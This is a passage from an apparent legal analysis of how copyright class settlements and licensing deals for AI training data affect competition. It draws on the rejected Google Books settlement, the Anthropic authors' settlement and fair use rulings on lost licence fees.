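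These groups have a direct interest in the outcome. The Authors Guild is suing AI companies while helping to build a market for licences, and it partners with Created by Humans, which sells them. The Copyright Alliance (2023) disclosed that its members include generative AI developers such as Adobe, Oracle and Getty. A developer with its own image archive could gain twice from compulsory payment, by selling licences and by having its competitors pay for the kind of material it already owns. Copyright owners could therefore have the same motive that Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect in AI companies.

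The Copyright Alliance argues in its position paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the many existing deals weigh against fair use under the fourth factor. It does not dispute that licences can make it harder for others to train for free. Lemley and Noti-Victor fear this effect, but the Alliance sees it as copyright working properly.

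## The Google Books settlement and rights only one firm would have held

A class settlement that Google, authors and publishers proposed in 2008 would have given Google rights to millions of books that no competitor could have bought. An ordinary licence leaves the owner free to license the same material to others. A federal judge in New York rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because of its effect on competition. It remains the clearest case in which critics attacked a copyright settlement as a barrier to entry.

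Google began scanning the collections of major research libraries in 2004. Judge Denny Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, wrote that it had scanned more than 12 million books, including millions still in copyright, without asking the owners for permission. People could search the full text, but for books in copyright Google showed only snippets, a few lines around the search term. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and Google argued that its use was fair use. The two sides announced a settlement in October 2008 and, after hundreds of objections, signed a revised version a year later.

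### What Google would have paid and received

Under the *Amended Settlement Agreement* of November 2009, Google would have paid at least $45 million for the books it had already scanned, including at least $60 for each book whose owner filed a claim. (Anthropic later agreed to pay about fifty times as much per book.) Google would have spent another $34.5 million on notifying the class and starting a Book Rights Registry, a body run by authors and publishers that would find owners and pass on their money. Google could then have sold whole books online, sold libraries a subscription to the entire collection, and placed advertisements beside the pages. Owners would have received 63% of the revenue.

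Under the settlement, Google would have needed the owner's permission to display any part of a book that was still on sale. If a book was out of print, Google could usually have shown readers up to 20% of the pages for free and sold access to the rest, unless the owner told it to stop. Google could also have used the text of any book in its products in ways that displayed nothing to the public. That permission might have covered training a language model, although nobody was negotiating over language models in 2009.

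The release was unusually broad because it covered Google's future conduct as well as its past conduct. The owners would have given up claims over anything Google later did that the agreement authorised, so the release was in effect a licence that could last as long as the copyrights did.

The licence was formally non-exclusive, and owners could offer the same terms to Google's direct competitors. But with a few exceptions, owners could not let anyone else use Google's digital copies without Google's consent. A competitor with an owner's permission would still have had to find the book and scan it again.

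### How silence would have become a licence

The non-exclusive clause was no use for orphan works, which are books still in copyright whose owners nobody can find. Google would have obtained the rights to them in four steps:

1. A company that wants to sell copies of a book needs the owner's permission. If it cannot find the owner, it cannot get permission, however much it is willing to pay.
2. Owners who have never heard of the class action, or do not know that they own a copyright, do not opt out, so the settlement binds them.
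3. With the judge's approval, their silence would have counted as consent to Google's future sales.
4. A competitor would have had nobody from whom to buy the same consent.

The agreement did not forbid the Registry from licensing books to other companies, but the Registry could do so only as far as the law allowed. The U.S. Department of Justice (2009) told the court that the parties themselves believed the Registry could not license a book without its owner's consent. Google would have had that consent only because it was the defendant in the lawsuit.

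A competitor could have copied millions of books, waited for a class action, and tried to settle it on similar terms. The Department thought this was unlikely to work and should not be encouraged. The competitor would also have risked statutory damages of at least $750 for each registered book, whereas Google would have paid $60 per book under the settlement.

Missing owners seldom sue, so the risk from any one orphan work may be small, but a company cannot tell in advance which owners will turn up. One objector from Texas wrote to Chin about a memoir that her grandfather had self-published in 1988. It would have looked like an orphan to Google because the author was dead and there was no publisher to ask, but the family knew that his three daughters owned it.

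Google would have had a similar advantage with books whose ownership was in dispute. Many older publishing contracts do not mention digital rights, so author and publisher may both claim them. The settlement set out how to resolve these disputes, but only for Google's uses. For most out-of-print books first published before 1987, for example, the author would have received 65% of the owners' share and the publisher 35%. Anyone else wanting to sell such books would have had to work out who owned the rights, one contract at a time.

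These books mattered most for library subscriptions. The Department argued that a company selling an incomplete collection could not compete effectively with one selling a complete collection. Amazon had been scanning books with permission since 2002 and had about three million titles, while Google had scanned or was about to scan tens of millions.

This barrier is more direct than the one Lemley and Noti-Victor describe for AI licences, which depends on what later judges decide. The settlement would have put competitors at a disadvantage on orphan works as soon as it took effect.

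### The objectors and the Justice Department

Chin received about 500 submissions, the vast majority of them hostile, and some 6,800 class members opted out. Amazon and Microsoft, which competed with Google, were among the objectors. They could object as class members because they owned copyrights in books. Microsoft's lawyer complained that other companies had done the costly work of getting permission while Google "took a shortcut". A lawyer for the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, said Google would be able to scan books without risking statutory damages "for something like 150 years".

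Amazon and Microsoft had commercial reasons to object. Amazon sold digital books, and the settlement would have given it a large new competitor. But many objectors had no such interest, including academic authors and the governments of France and Germany. Some supporters also had a strong case. The National Federation of the Blind pointed to an estimated 30 million Americans who could not read print and would have gained access to the collection.

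The Justice Department had two competition concerns. The first was that authors and publishers, who normally compete, would set prices together. They had agreed on a single revenue share, and by default a Google algorithm would set the retail price of each book. The Registry, which publishers would have controlled, would also have influenced the price of orphan works that compete with those publishers' books. The second concern was that only Google would hold the rights to orphan works. The original deal included a clause that would have prevented some competitors from getting better terms than Google.

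The parties dropped that clause and made other changes, but the U.S. Department of Justice still opposed the settlement. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2010) called this use of a class action "a bridge too far" and found that the revisions did nothing about Google's exclusive position. The Department also worried about web search, where Google already had more than 70% of the advertising market, because people would have another reason to use Google if only Google could search these books.

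In 2009 the Department's preferred way to protect competition was to give other companies access to the orphan works comparable to Google's. A settlement over articles in electronic databases offered a partial precedent, since it had let many companies besides the defendants share the benefits. But a few months later the Department acknowledged that if the class representatives had no authority to license missing owners' books to Google, they had none to license them to Amazon either. Opening the deal to everyone would have helped competition by binding the missing owners to even more companies.

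An opt-in settlement, covering only owners who agreed to join, would have avoided this problem. It would also have left out the orphan works, whose owners cannot be found and so could not have opted in.

### Why Chin rejected the settlement

Chin first applied the usual tests of fairness, most of which favoured approval. The lawyers had negotiated in good faith, the case was risky for both sides, and the money was reasonable. He then took the objections in turn. The page counts below are approximate, and the full opinion is 48 pages, including front and back matter.

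| Objection | Chin's conclusion | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Class members had too little notice | Rejected: the parties had sent 1.26 million notices in 36 languages | 1 |
| The named plaintiffs did not represent everyone | A substantial question | 1 |
| The deal went beyond the lawsuit | Accepted: it exceeded what Rule 23 allows | 9 |
| The deal conflicted with copyright law | Troubling, but he did not decide whether it broke the statute | 6 |
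| The deal would harm competition | Google would have a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works | 3 |
| Google would learn what people read | A real concern, but not enough by itself | 1 |
| The deal violated international law | Undecided, but another reason to leave the matter to Congress | 5 |

Chin wrote most about the scope of the deal, which he criticized on three grounds. First, he thought Congress, not a group of private companies and authors, should decide who looks after orphan works. Second, the release went far beyond the lawsuit, which was about scanning and snippets. Google had never sold whole books without permission, and its own lawyer conceded that it would not have tried to defend doing so. Third, the named plaintiffs' interests differed from those of the missing owners. If fewer owners came forward, Google would have more unclaimed books to sell, so the parties had little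 reason to look for missing owners.

His concern about copyright law was closely related. In an ordinary class action, people who do nothing may lose a claim for money over past conduct. Under the settlement, they would have lost control of their property, although a copyright owner is normally entitled to withhold permission by doing nothing.

Competition was a supporting reason for Chin's decision to reject the settlement. He mentioned Google's "significant advantage over competitors" on his second page, so it was not an afterthought. But his section on antitrust is short and consists largely of quotations from the Justice Department and the objectors. He did not define a market or find that anyone had violated antitrust law. He said that privacy concerns alone would not have been enough to reject the settlement, but did not say whether competition concerns alone would have been.

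Readers at the time also emphasised issues other than competition. WIPO's *The Amended Google Book Settlement* presents the decision as about representation and the scope of the relief. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* (2011) notes that Chin largely agreed with the Justice Department, whose main objection was to using a class action for a new business arrangement. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept in their law review article that Chin relied primarily on arguments other than competition.

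The case is therefore a weak precedent for rejecting a settlement simply because it hurts the defendant's competitors. The Justice Department told Chin that the parties could properly settle the claims over past scanning. If the settlement had covered only those claims, most of his objections would not have applied, even if Google's competitors could not have afforded the same payment.

### What to compare the settlement with

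Scholars disagreed about whether the settlement would harm competition, largely because they compared it with different alternatives. In *Why the Google Books Settlement is Procompetitive*, Elhauge (2010) compared it with having no settlement, in which case nobody could lawfully sell orphan works. The settlement would let Google sell them, and Elhauge argued that readers are better off with one seller than with none. In Competition Policy International, Elhauge added that whether someone could imagine a better deal was irrelevant.

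Elhauge also argued that Google would not have a monopoly over any book that a competitor would otherwise have sold. If Amazon put an out-of-print book back on sale, it would count as commercially available, and Google would by default have to stop selling it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who followed the case closely, replied in Laboratorium's *Einer Elhauge Is a Clever, Clever Man* (2009) that the argument was not conclusive. He thought one of the main antitrust problems was that Google would gain exclusive access to unclaimed books by improper means. Elhauge's argument works only for books whose owners Amazon could find, because Amazon had no lawful way to sell orphan works.

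Lemley (2009) also defended the settlement, noting that many of the books were otherwise available only to people who could get to a major research library. Marina Lao later defended it too in her article *The Perfect Is the Enemy of the Good*.

Randal Picker (2009), in *The Google Book Search Settlement*, objected that Google's pricing algorithm would aim to maximise revenue for each book, whereas competition between owners would push prices down towards costs. Picker considered the orphan works even more important, because the opt-out class action gave Google rights it could not have negotiated for. Picker objected to how Google would have obtained its monopoly rather than to high prices as such, and told a congressional committee that American antitrust law lets a company charge high prices if it obtained its monopoly legitimately.

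Pamela Samuelson wrote to Chin on behalf of academic authors, warning that "Google and Google alone" would have a licence to sell millions of books for decades. Many academics wanted orphan works to be free for anyone to use. Samuelson was thus comparing the settlement with open access, which only Congress could have provided.

Elhauge's comparison is the right one if nothing would have replaced the settlement. Congress's failure to pass orphan works bills in 2006 and 2008 supports that view. But a bad settlement can make a better arrangement less likely. Once Google was selling the books, Congress might have felt less pressure to act, and Google would have had a reason to oppose a law that let in its competitors. The Justice Department was worried enough to ask for assurances that the deal would not obstruct future legislation.

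Google had financial ties to two of the settlement's defenders. A brief for the settlement by Elhauge and others disclosed that Google had funded his research for it. Lemley disclosed that he represented Google in the case, that it had paid him, and that it employed his wife. In 2026, Lemley and Noti-Victor use the settlement as an example of anticompetitive acquiescence. They mention Lemley's earlier role and add a harm that most critics had overlooked at the time. If Chin had approved the deal, there would have been no fair use ruling in the case, and owners could have cited Google's payments against the next company that wanted to make books searchable.

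### Releasing claims about the future

Grimmelmann argued in *The Elephantine Google Books Settlement* (2011) that the settlement's essential feature was its use of an opt-out class action to bind copyright owners to future uses of their books by a single defendant. He argued that the copyright, class action and antitrust objections all stemmed from this feature.

Two years later, in *Future Conduct and the Limits of Class-Action Settlements*, Grimmelmann proposed a general rule that a class settlement should release a claim about future conduct only if the class could have lost that claim at trial. If the authors had gone to trial and lost, they would have had to accept scanning and snippets in future. They could still have sued if Google started selling whole books, because the trial would not have been about sales. Under this rule, the parties could have settled the dispute over search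 but not created the bookshop.

The reasoning is that neither class members nor judges can sensibly price conduct that has not happened yet. A company already released from liability for future conduct also has less reason to be careful.

Xiyin Tang's *The Class Action as Licensing and Reform Device* (2022), by contrast, emphasizes how much licensing a class settlement can accomplish. No company can bargain separately with the owners of millions of works, but it can settle with all of them at once. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Whether a settlement helps a new developer depends mainly on who can use the resulting licence. If it is open to everyone at the same price, a start-up avoids the cost of finding and negotiating with each owner. If only the defendant can use it, the start-up still has those costs and its established competitor does not.

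### Whether the rejection helped competition

Chin urged the parties to try an opt-in deal, but they never reached one, according to Encyclopedia.pub. In 2013 an appeals court overturned his certification of the authors as a class. In 2015 the same court ruled for Google on fair use, because the search tool gave people information about books and did not replace them. The Authors Guild (2015) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that other appeals courts used a stricter test, but the Court declined.

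Other companies therefore gained a right they might not have had under the settlement. They can scan books for a search tool without paying, and cite the ruling if an owner sues. Lemley and Noti-Victor conclude that the rejection offered the promise of more competition in search and digital books, but admit that this promise "didn't fully materialize", in part because Google remains so dominant in search. They name one beneficiary, the Internet Archive, which relied on the ruling to collect other kinds of material and make them searchable.

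Google's continued dominance suggests that the law was not its competitors' main obstacle. A search engine that wants to match Google's book collection may now copy the books without paying rights holders, but it still has to borrow and scan millions of them and then persuade people to switch. Rejecting the settlement may still have mattered, since Google might have been even stronger with exclusive access to millions of books.

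The rejection did even less for the sale of orphan works. Picker wrote afterwards that exclusive access to them might have given Google a decisive advantage over other digital libraries, and he hoped for a system open to many users. The 2015 ruling did not create one, because it covered search and snippets but not the sale of whole books. No other firm gained the special right that Google lost, and readers lost free previews of up to 20% of a book. Elhauge predicted that if Google could not sell these books, nobody would, and that has held up fairly well.

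Chin's rejection of the settlement may have its largest effect on competition in AI, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time. Lemley and Noti-Victor expect that if AI developers win their fair use cases, it will be largely because of the 2015 ruling. A start-up that trains a model on books it has bought and scanned can now rely on that precedent, which would probably not exist if Chin had approved the settlement.

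## What Rule 23 review tests, and the Anthropic authors' settlement

When Chin considered the Google Books deal, Rule 23(e) required only that a class settlement be "fair, reasonable, and adequate", and judges decided for themselves what that meant. Since 2018 the rule has listed what a judge must consider. The listed factors concern whether the deal is good for the class, and don't mention the defendant's competitors. Two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied them to Anthropic's settlement with authors. Alsup explained his preliminary approval in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), and Martínez-Olguín explained her final approval in *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

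### What the judge must consider

Judges review class settlements because class members cannot easily supervise their lawyers. Suppose a case could settle for $100 million, with $80 million for the class and $20 million for its lawyers. The defendant and the lawyers would both prefer a $60 million settlement that pays the lawyers half. The defendant would save $40 million and the lawyers would gain $10 million, while the class would lose $50 million.

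To prevent such deals, Rule 23(e)(2) requires a hearing, and the judge must consider whether:

- the named plaintiffs and class counsel have represented the class adequately
- the two sides negotiated at arm's length, each bargaining for itself
- the relief is adequate, given the costs, risks and delay of a trial, the method of paying class members, the lawyers' fees and any side agreements
- the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other

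In *Bartz*, the named plaintiffs were authors and their companies, although publishers also own rights in many of the books. Alsup thought the lack of a publisher among the named plaintiffs might become a problem, but no objector later challenged them. On the second criterion, he noted that the lawyers had taken tens of depositions and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages before they signed a term sheet in August 2025. Both sides therefore had a good idea of what the case was worth.

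The payment of about $3,000 a book was adequate when measured against what the authors might have won at trial. Alsup thought they had a strong case over the pirated downloads but could still lose and get nothing. If they won, the total for the 482,460 books on the settlement's list could range from the $72 billion maximum down to $96 million, because the law allows as little as $200 a book if the infringer reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. Martínez-Olguín added that an enormous verdict might not survive an appeal, because some courts doubt that the Constitution allows statutory damages on that scale.

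The fourth criterion was simpler. Each book gets the same amount because Anthropic pirated them all in the same way. If an author and a publisher both own rights in a book, they can usually choose an even split, but owners of textbooks and similar works have to work out the shares from their contracts.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind both judges, also uses an older list called the Hanlon factors, named after the 1998 case Hanlon v. Chrysler. Many overlap with the rule. The others include the strength of the plaintiffs' case, the risk that the class will be decertified before trial, how much evidence the lawyers have gathered, what experienced counsel think of the deal and how class members react to it.

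Martínez-Olguín's order left out one factor on the full list, whether a government body is taking part. Government participation is the most likely way for evidence about competition to reach the judge, and the Justice Department's objections influenced Chin's decision. A 2005 law requires defendants to notify federal and state officials of any proposed class settlement. In the Anthropic case, Alsup noted in October 2025 that regulators had received notice and had not got involved.

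### Two meanings of collusion

Judges also check a settlement for collusion, which in class action law means a deal between the defendant and class counsel at the class's expense, as in the $60 million example. Lawyers seldom leave direct evidence of collusion, so judges look for signs of it in the settlement's terms.

In 2011, the Ninth Circuit reviewed a settlement over Bluetooth headsets that gave buyers no money, while charities would get $100,000 and the lawyers up to $800,000. The court set out three signs that a settlement may favor the lawyers over the class. The first is a fee out of proportion to what the class receives. The second is a "clear sailing" clause, in which the defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee request. The third is reversion, where money that the judge refuses to award the lawyers goes back to the defendant. A clear sailing clause and reversion are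 worse together, because the defendant has promised not to oppose the fee and the class gains nothing if the judge cuts it.

Anthropic's settlement had none of these features. It capped the lawyers' fee request at 25% of the fund and left Anthropic free to challenge that request. If the judge cut the fee, the savings would go to class members. The lawyers also agreed to collect their fee only as class members were paid.

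In antitrust law, collusion usually means a deal between the parties at the expense of competitors or consumers. Such a settlement can still pass every test in Rule 23. Suppose a defendant expects to earn an extra $500 million if a settlement keeps a competitor out, and offers the class $100 million of it. The class is better off, so the relief looks more adequate. If the lawyers' fee stays the same, it also becomes a smaller share of the total. Excluding the competitor would therefore make a court more likely to approve the settlement.

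Martínez-Olguín's finding of no sign of collusion is therefore about the authors and their lawyers. It has no bearing on whether the deal makes it harder for new AI developers to enter the market.

Review can be lenient even in protecting class members. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a $62 million settlement over location data. All of the money went to lawyers and outside organisations, because the judges agreed that paying every class member was infeasible.

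### What Anthropic got for $1.5 billion

The release covers only the books on the settlement's list, and only what Anthropic did with them before August 25, 2025. The books' owners gave up claims over the pirated downloads and the copying that followed, including copying for training. They kept any claims over text that Anthropic's models produce and over conduct after the cutoff, so they could sue again if Anthropic downloaded the same books from a pirate site. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence.

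Anthropic therefore paid $1.5 billion without getting a licence to train future models on any book. One objector complained that this kind of release was too narrow, but Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release is good for the class because its members can still sue over future misconduct. A narrow release is also better for Anthropic's competitors than a broad one, because an entrant that wants to train on the same books has the same rights over them as Anthropic does.

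The Google Books settlement would have been much worse for a competitor, because it would have let Google sell books whose owners nobody could find. Under the Anthropic settlement, if no owner of a book responded, the owners would receive nothing and could no longer sue over the claims it covered, according to the class notice, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC notice*. By April 2026, nobody had claimed about 42,000 of the listed books. For most of these, Anthropic no longer faces the risk of a lawsuit over its past copying, but it gained no right to use them. A competitor that never pirated the books doesn't face that risk either.

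Alsup pointed out that Anthropic would pay at least ten times as much per book as the most Google had offered in the Google Books settlement, which was "rejected for releasing future claims". The release in the Anthropic settlement would satisfy the rule that Grimmelmann proposed after Google Books, because it covers only claims the authors could have lost at trial.

An entrant that had used the same pirate libraries could not rely on Anthropic's release, and plaintiffs would probably ask it for at least $3,000 a book. For as many books as Anthropic's list contains, that would be over $1.4 billion, which few start-ups could pay. But a company that has not started yet can avoid this cost by buying and scanning books, as Alsup held Anthropic was entitled to do, although that takes longer and costs more than downloading.

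How much Anthropic's products benefited from the piracy is uncertain. The settlement quotes the company's statement that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. Alsup found that Anthropic had copied some pirated books to train language models, but the statement could still be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. If it is true, newcomers are not competing against Anthropic products trained on those pirated books.

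The settlement may affect entry less directly if people treat $3,000 as the market price for training AI on a book. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, calls it the first "court-recognised" value for training data, but also explains, correctly, that the money pays for piracy, not training. Martínez-Olguín decided that the sum was fair given the risks of a trial, not that a developer who buys a book owes its author another $3,000 to train on it.

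Anthropic may also have settled simply because of the pressure of facing a class action. In the summer of 2025, it asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a class. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits. Companies facing class actions often say this, but with so much at stake it is easy to believe.

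### Who may object

Any class member can object to a proposed settlement, but must give specific grounds and say whether the objection applies to one person, part of the class or the whole class. People outside the class have no standing to object, and Martínez-Olguín struck their objections from the record for that reason. A start-up would therefore have no right to object, even if it could prove the settlement would put it out of business, unless it owned the rights to one of the listed books.

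Amazon objected to the Google Books settlement as a copyright owner. It also publishes books that Anthropic pirated, but it is a major investor in Anthropic. In the comments on Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, one author published by Amazon understood that Amazon had given up its share of the payments to its authors because of the conflict of interest. If this one account is right, Amazon, the class member most likely to understand the competition issues, had a reason to stay out of the case.

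An objector who loses can appeal. In *Devlin v. Scardelletti* (2002), Robert Devlin, a retired worker, had objected to a settlement that took away cost-of-living increases under a union pension plan. He was not a named plaintiff, but the Supreme Court held that class members who object on time may appeal without first becoming formal parties, because the settlement binds them.

Objectors can abuse this right. An appeal may delay payments to the whole class for a year or more, so some objectors used to appeal weak cases and then demand money to drop them. Since 2018, nobody may give an objector money or anything else of value to withdraw an objection or drop an appeal unless a judge approves it after a hearing. If a competitor did have standing, the defendant could not offer it a cheap licence to drop its objection or appeal without a judge's approval.

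### What the objectors wanted

Martínez-Olguín considered submissions from 54 people and companies, a few of them supportive, and overruled every objection. The table groups the objections by subject and gives the approximate number of objectors she cites for each. Many objectors raised more than one point.

| Complaint | Objectors | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The list left out books, or the rules for inclusion were too strict | 29 | Owners of unlisted books can still sue |
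| The payment was too small | 20 | This ignored the risks of a trial |
| Anthropic should do more than pay | 17 | Such remedies went beyond the settlement |
| The lawyers wanted too much | 8 | She had reduced their fee |
| Class counsel represented the class poorly | 4 | The complaints had no merit |
| The notice was late, unclear or incomplete | 4 | Notices reached owners of 99.5% of the books |
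| The process for settling disputes favoured publishers | 2 | She had checked the neutral decision-maker for conflicts |

None of these objections, as she describes them, was about competition among AI developers. The closest were two requests for new licensing schemes, which might have helped other developers if open to everyone. Other objectors wanted changes that would probably have made entry harder. One asked her to stop developers from training on scanned books, the cheapest lawful way for a newcomer to use books.

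Bishop (2026) argued in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that the plan would divert most of the authors' money to publishers. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, Bishop also objected that the class left out more than two million foreign and unregistered works. Adding those works at $3,000 each would have raised the total by more than $6 billion.

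Copyright owners have good reasons to ask for more money and more coverage, but a larger settlement raises what the next defendant can expect to pay. Those with standing to object usually want the opposite of what an entrant would want, so the lack of a competition objection is weak evidence that the deal did not affect competition.

Most class members were satisfied enough to take part. By April 2026 they had claimed 91.3% of the listed books, an exceptionally high rate for a class action. They submitted only 350 valid opt-outs on time, covering 1,802 books.

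### Fees, appeals and payments

Judge Martínez-Olguín was toughest on the lawyers' fees. Class counsel first asked for $300 million, then lowered the request to $187.5 million, or 12.5% of the fund. She compared this with the lodestar, the lawyers' hours multiplied by their hourly rates, which came to $27.1 million, including hours they still expected to work. The request was almost seven times as much, and she thought it would be a windfall. She awarded $101.6 million, or 3.75 times the lodestar, and held back a tenth of it until the lawyers account for how they distributed the settlement money. She also cut the award for each of the three named plaintiffs from $50,000 to $15,000.

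Two appeals concern only these fees, and both come from groups of lawyers outside the appointed class counsel who want a share. Under the settlement agreement, a dispute solely about fees cannot delay payments to the class, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026).

A class member filed a third appeal on August 31, after Martínez-Olguín overruled her objection. According to Writer Beware, she is unhappy about the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. The court told her to file again because she had used the wrong form. None of the appellants has asked the Ninth Circuit to consider the settlement's effect on competition.

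The payments went ahead anyway. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first round was due to go out in the week of November 23, at about 70% of the total for each book. Faisal reports that the money has started to arrive, at $2,203.56 a book. If the owners of a book disagree about their shares, they have to wait for a later round.

Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest. The money was originally due by September 2027, but it is due sooner if the company raises enough money. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, so Faisal puts the new deadline at about December 19. Paying in instalments adds to the timing advantage that Lemley and Noti-Victor describe, but the interest reduces the benefit.

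The settlement has not ended Anthropic's disputes over pirated books. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that opt-out plaintiffs and Anthropic have agreed to private mediation by June 14, 2027. A private settlement could include a licence for future training.

### Whether judges should weigh effects on outsiders

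One way to fill the gap in Rule 23 would be to make judges consider how a class settlement affects people outside the class. Judges already do something similar when the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust suit, because the Tunney Act of 1974 requires them to consider the settlement's effect on competition. The Department must publicly explain that effect and invite comments, and the judge may hear from outsiders or appoint experts. Judges have rarely rejected a settlement under this law, but it gives competitors a chance to be heard.

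The best argument for extending the idea is that a class settlement binds absent owners only because a judge approves it. Chin's approval would itself have given Google rights that no competitor could buy. It seems reasonable to expect a judge to consider the effect of such an order before signing it.

The effects on outsiders can also be easy to miss. When Anthropic settled, the Ninth Circuit had all the filings it needed to decide whether to hear the company's appeal against class certification. If the court had then ruled that the authors could not sue as a class, other developers in western states would have faced much less risk from pirated books. The settlement ended that possibility, though it also spared those developers a ruling for the authors that would have left them worse off. The authors had no reason to raise the issue because they were better off without the appeal.

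The main difficulty is finding someone to present the evidence. By the time of the hearing, the plaintiffs and the defendant both want the judge to approve the deal. A start-up that might suffer may not exist yet, or may be unable to pay lawyers and economists. The defendant's large competitors can afford them, but they may also benefit from a settlement that makes entry harder, so they would probably object only to a deal that hurt their own business.

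The Justice Department is better placed to do it. It already gets notice of class settlements, employs economists and can investigate. But the Department chooses its cases, and its priorities change with the administration. A judge who heard nothing from it could not tell whether it had found no problem or had not reviewed the settlement.

Non-profit groups can ask to file a brief or write to the judge. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) describes the association's October letter, which complained that the process for dividing payments was confusing and favoured publishers. The association was not a party to the case. A group concerned about competition could write a similar letter, but it could not demand documents from Anthropic or appeal if the judge ignored it.

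Even a judge with good evidence would have to guess what would happen without the settlement. If Martínez-Olguín had rejected the Anthropic deal to protect competition, the case might have gone to trial. A verdict near the $72 billion maximum could have destroyed one of the three leading developers and left the frontier more concentrated. Anthropic might equally have won, or the two sides might have agreed on a slightly different sum a few months later. Lawyers' fees are much easier to review, because a judge can compare them with the hours worked and with awards in other cases.

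Rejecting the settlement would also have hurt authors. They had waited almost two years for a decision, and many earn little from writing. It is hard to justify making them wait longer so that future AI companies might face less competition from Anthropic.

A narrower test would avoid most of this guesswork. The judge could ask whether the settlement gives the defendant any right that a competitor could not get on similar terms. That would mainly require reading the agreement and finding out who else could grant the right. The Google Books settlement would have failed because competitors could not have licensed the orphan works on similar terms. Anthropic's would pass because it gives the company no rights to future use.

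Lemley and Noti-Victor worry most that the payment itself might weaken the next developer's fair use defence, a harm this test would miss. But a judge approving a settlement cannot control how judges in later cases will use it, and those judges can decide for themselves how much a payment for piracy proves about a licensing market.

Either test would also apply only to class settlements. A developer that expected difficulty getting a class settlement approved could settle separately with the largest publishers and leave small authors to sue for themselves. This might be worse for entrants than a class settlement, because a private settlement can include an exclusive licence for future training.

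## Whether one firm's licence changes the law for others

Incumbents' payments can keep newcomers out through the courts only if judges treat one developer's licence as a reason why another developer should have paid. Rights holders expect judges to do this. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, argued in *The AI reckoning for publishers and platforms* (2025) that publishers demonstrate the importance of the fourth fair use factor, which concerns harm to the market for a work, "with the signing of each new licensing deal". American judges disagree about whether such deals should count. Two have refused to consider lost training fees, while another counted them even though the owner had refused to sell a licence.

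### The circularity problem

The difficulty is that lost licence fees count as harm only if the developer should have paid them:

1. To decide whether a developer may train on a book for free, a judge asks whether the training harms the market for the book.
2. The author says that it does, because the developer would otherwise have bought a licence.
3. But the developer needed a licence only if the training was not fair use, which is what the judge is trying to decide.
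4. If the judge counts the missing fee anyway, the author wins on the fourth factor in every case, since anyone who copies without paying could have paid.

Licences bought by other developers show that a market exists. But if those developers paid only because they were unsure of the law, as Gibson suggests cautious users often do, their payments are weak evidence of what fair use law is, however many of them paid.

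Judges cannot ignore licence fees either. A studio that films a novel without permission may increase sales of the book, but the novelist has still lost the fee for the film rights, which copyright law clearly gives to authors. Judges therefore need a way to tell which fees an owner is entitled to expect.

### Three decisions from New York

The federal appeals court in New York has dealt with this problem longer than any other court. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles to keep in their files. The court considered eight articles one researcher had copied. The publishers could not show they had lost many subscriptions, but by then companies could buy photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center. The majority held that lost licence fees count if they come from a market that is "traditional, reasonable,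 or likely to be developed". It also thought that an owner's claim to payment grows stronger as it becomes easier to pay for the use.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, objecting that the market for photocopying licences depended on the court's ruling that companies needed them. Texaco settled before the Supreme Court decided whether to hear the case, and agreed to take a licence from the Center.

The court limited this reasoning in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). The publisher had printed small images of seven Grateful Dead concert posters and tickets in an illustrated history of the band. It had tried to license them, failed to agree on a price, and used them anyway. It had also paid other owners for images in the same book. The court found the use transformative because the images served as historical evidence rather than as posters. It held that owners cannot take over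 a market for transformative uses by selling licences for them. It also held that a publisher's willingness to pay some owners does not prove it needed permission from the rest.

This decision is probably the best precedent for an AI start-up. Dorling Kindersley's own payments did not count against it, so there should be even less reason to count another company's payment against a start-up.

In the 2015 Google Books case, the authors argued that Google had deprived them of licence fees, citing the settlement that Judge Chin had rejected and the Copyright Clearance Center's licences. The court replied that those arrangements would have given readers much more of each book than Google's search results and snippets did, so they were poor evidence of a market for what Google was doing.

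The same comparison would make many AI deals less useful to rights holders, because the price often covers quoting and summarising articles as well as training on them.

Under these decisions, a judge first asks whether the use is transformative. If it is, the owner usually cannot count lost fees for that use; otherwise, the owner can count lost fees from any realistic market. This avoids the circular reasoning as long as the judge can decide whether training is transformative without looking at who has paid for it.

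### Two rulings from California

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training highly transformative, and neither would count lost licence fees for training as market harm. In *Bartz*, the authors suing Anthropic argued that its training had displaced an emerging market for such licences. Judge Alsup accepted that this market could develop, but wrote that it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

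Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same conclusion in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The 13 authors had some evidence of demand for licences, because Meta had discussed them with publishers before turning to pirate libraries. Chhabria still refused to count the lost fees, because counting them would make the fourth factor favour the owner in every case. On this reasoning, proof that every frontier developer buys licences would not help an author win.

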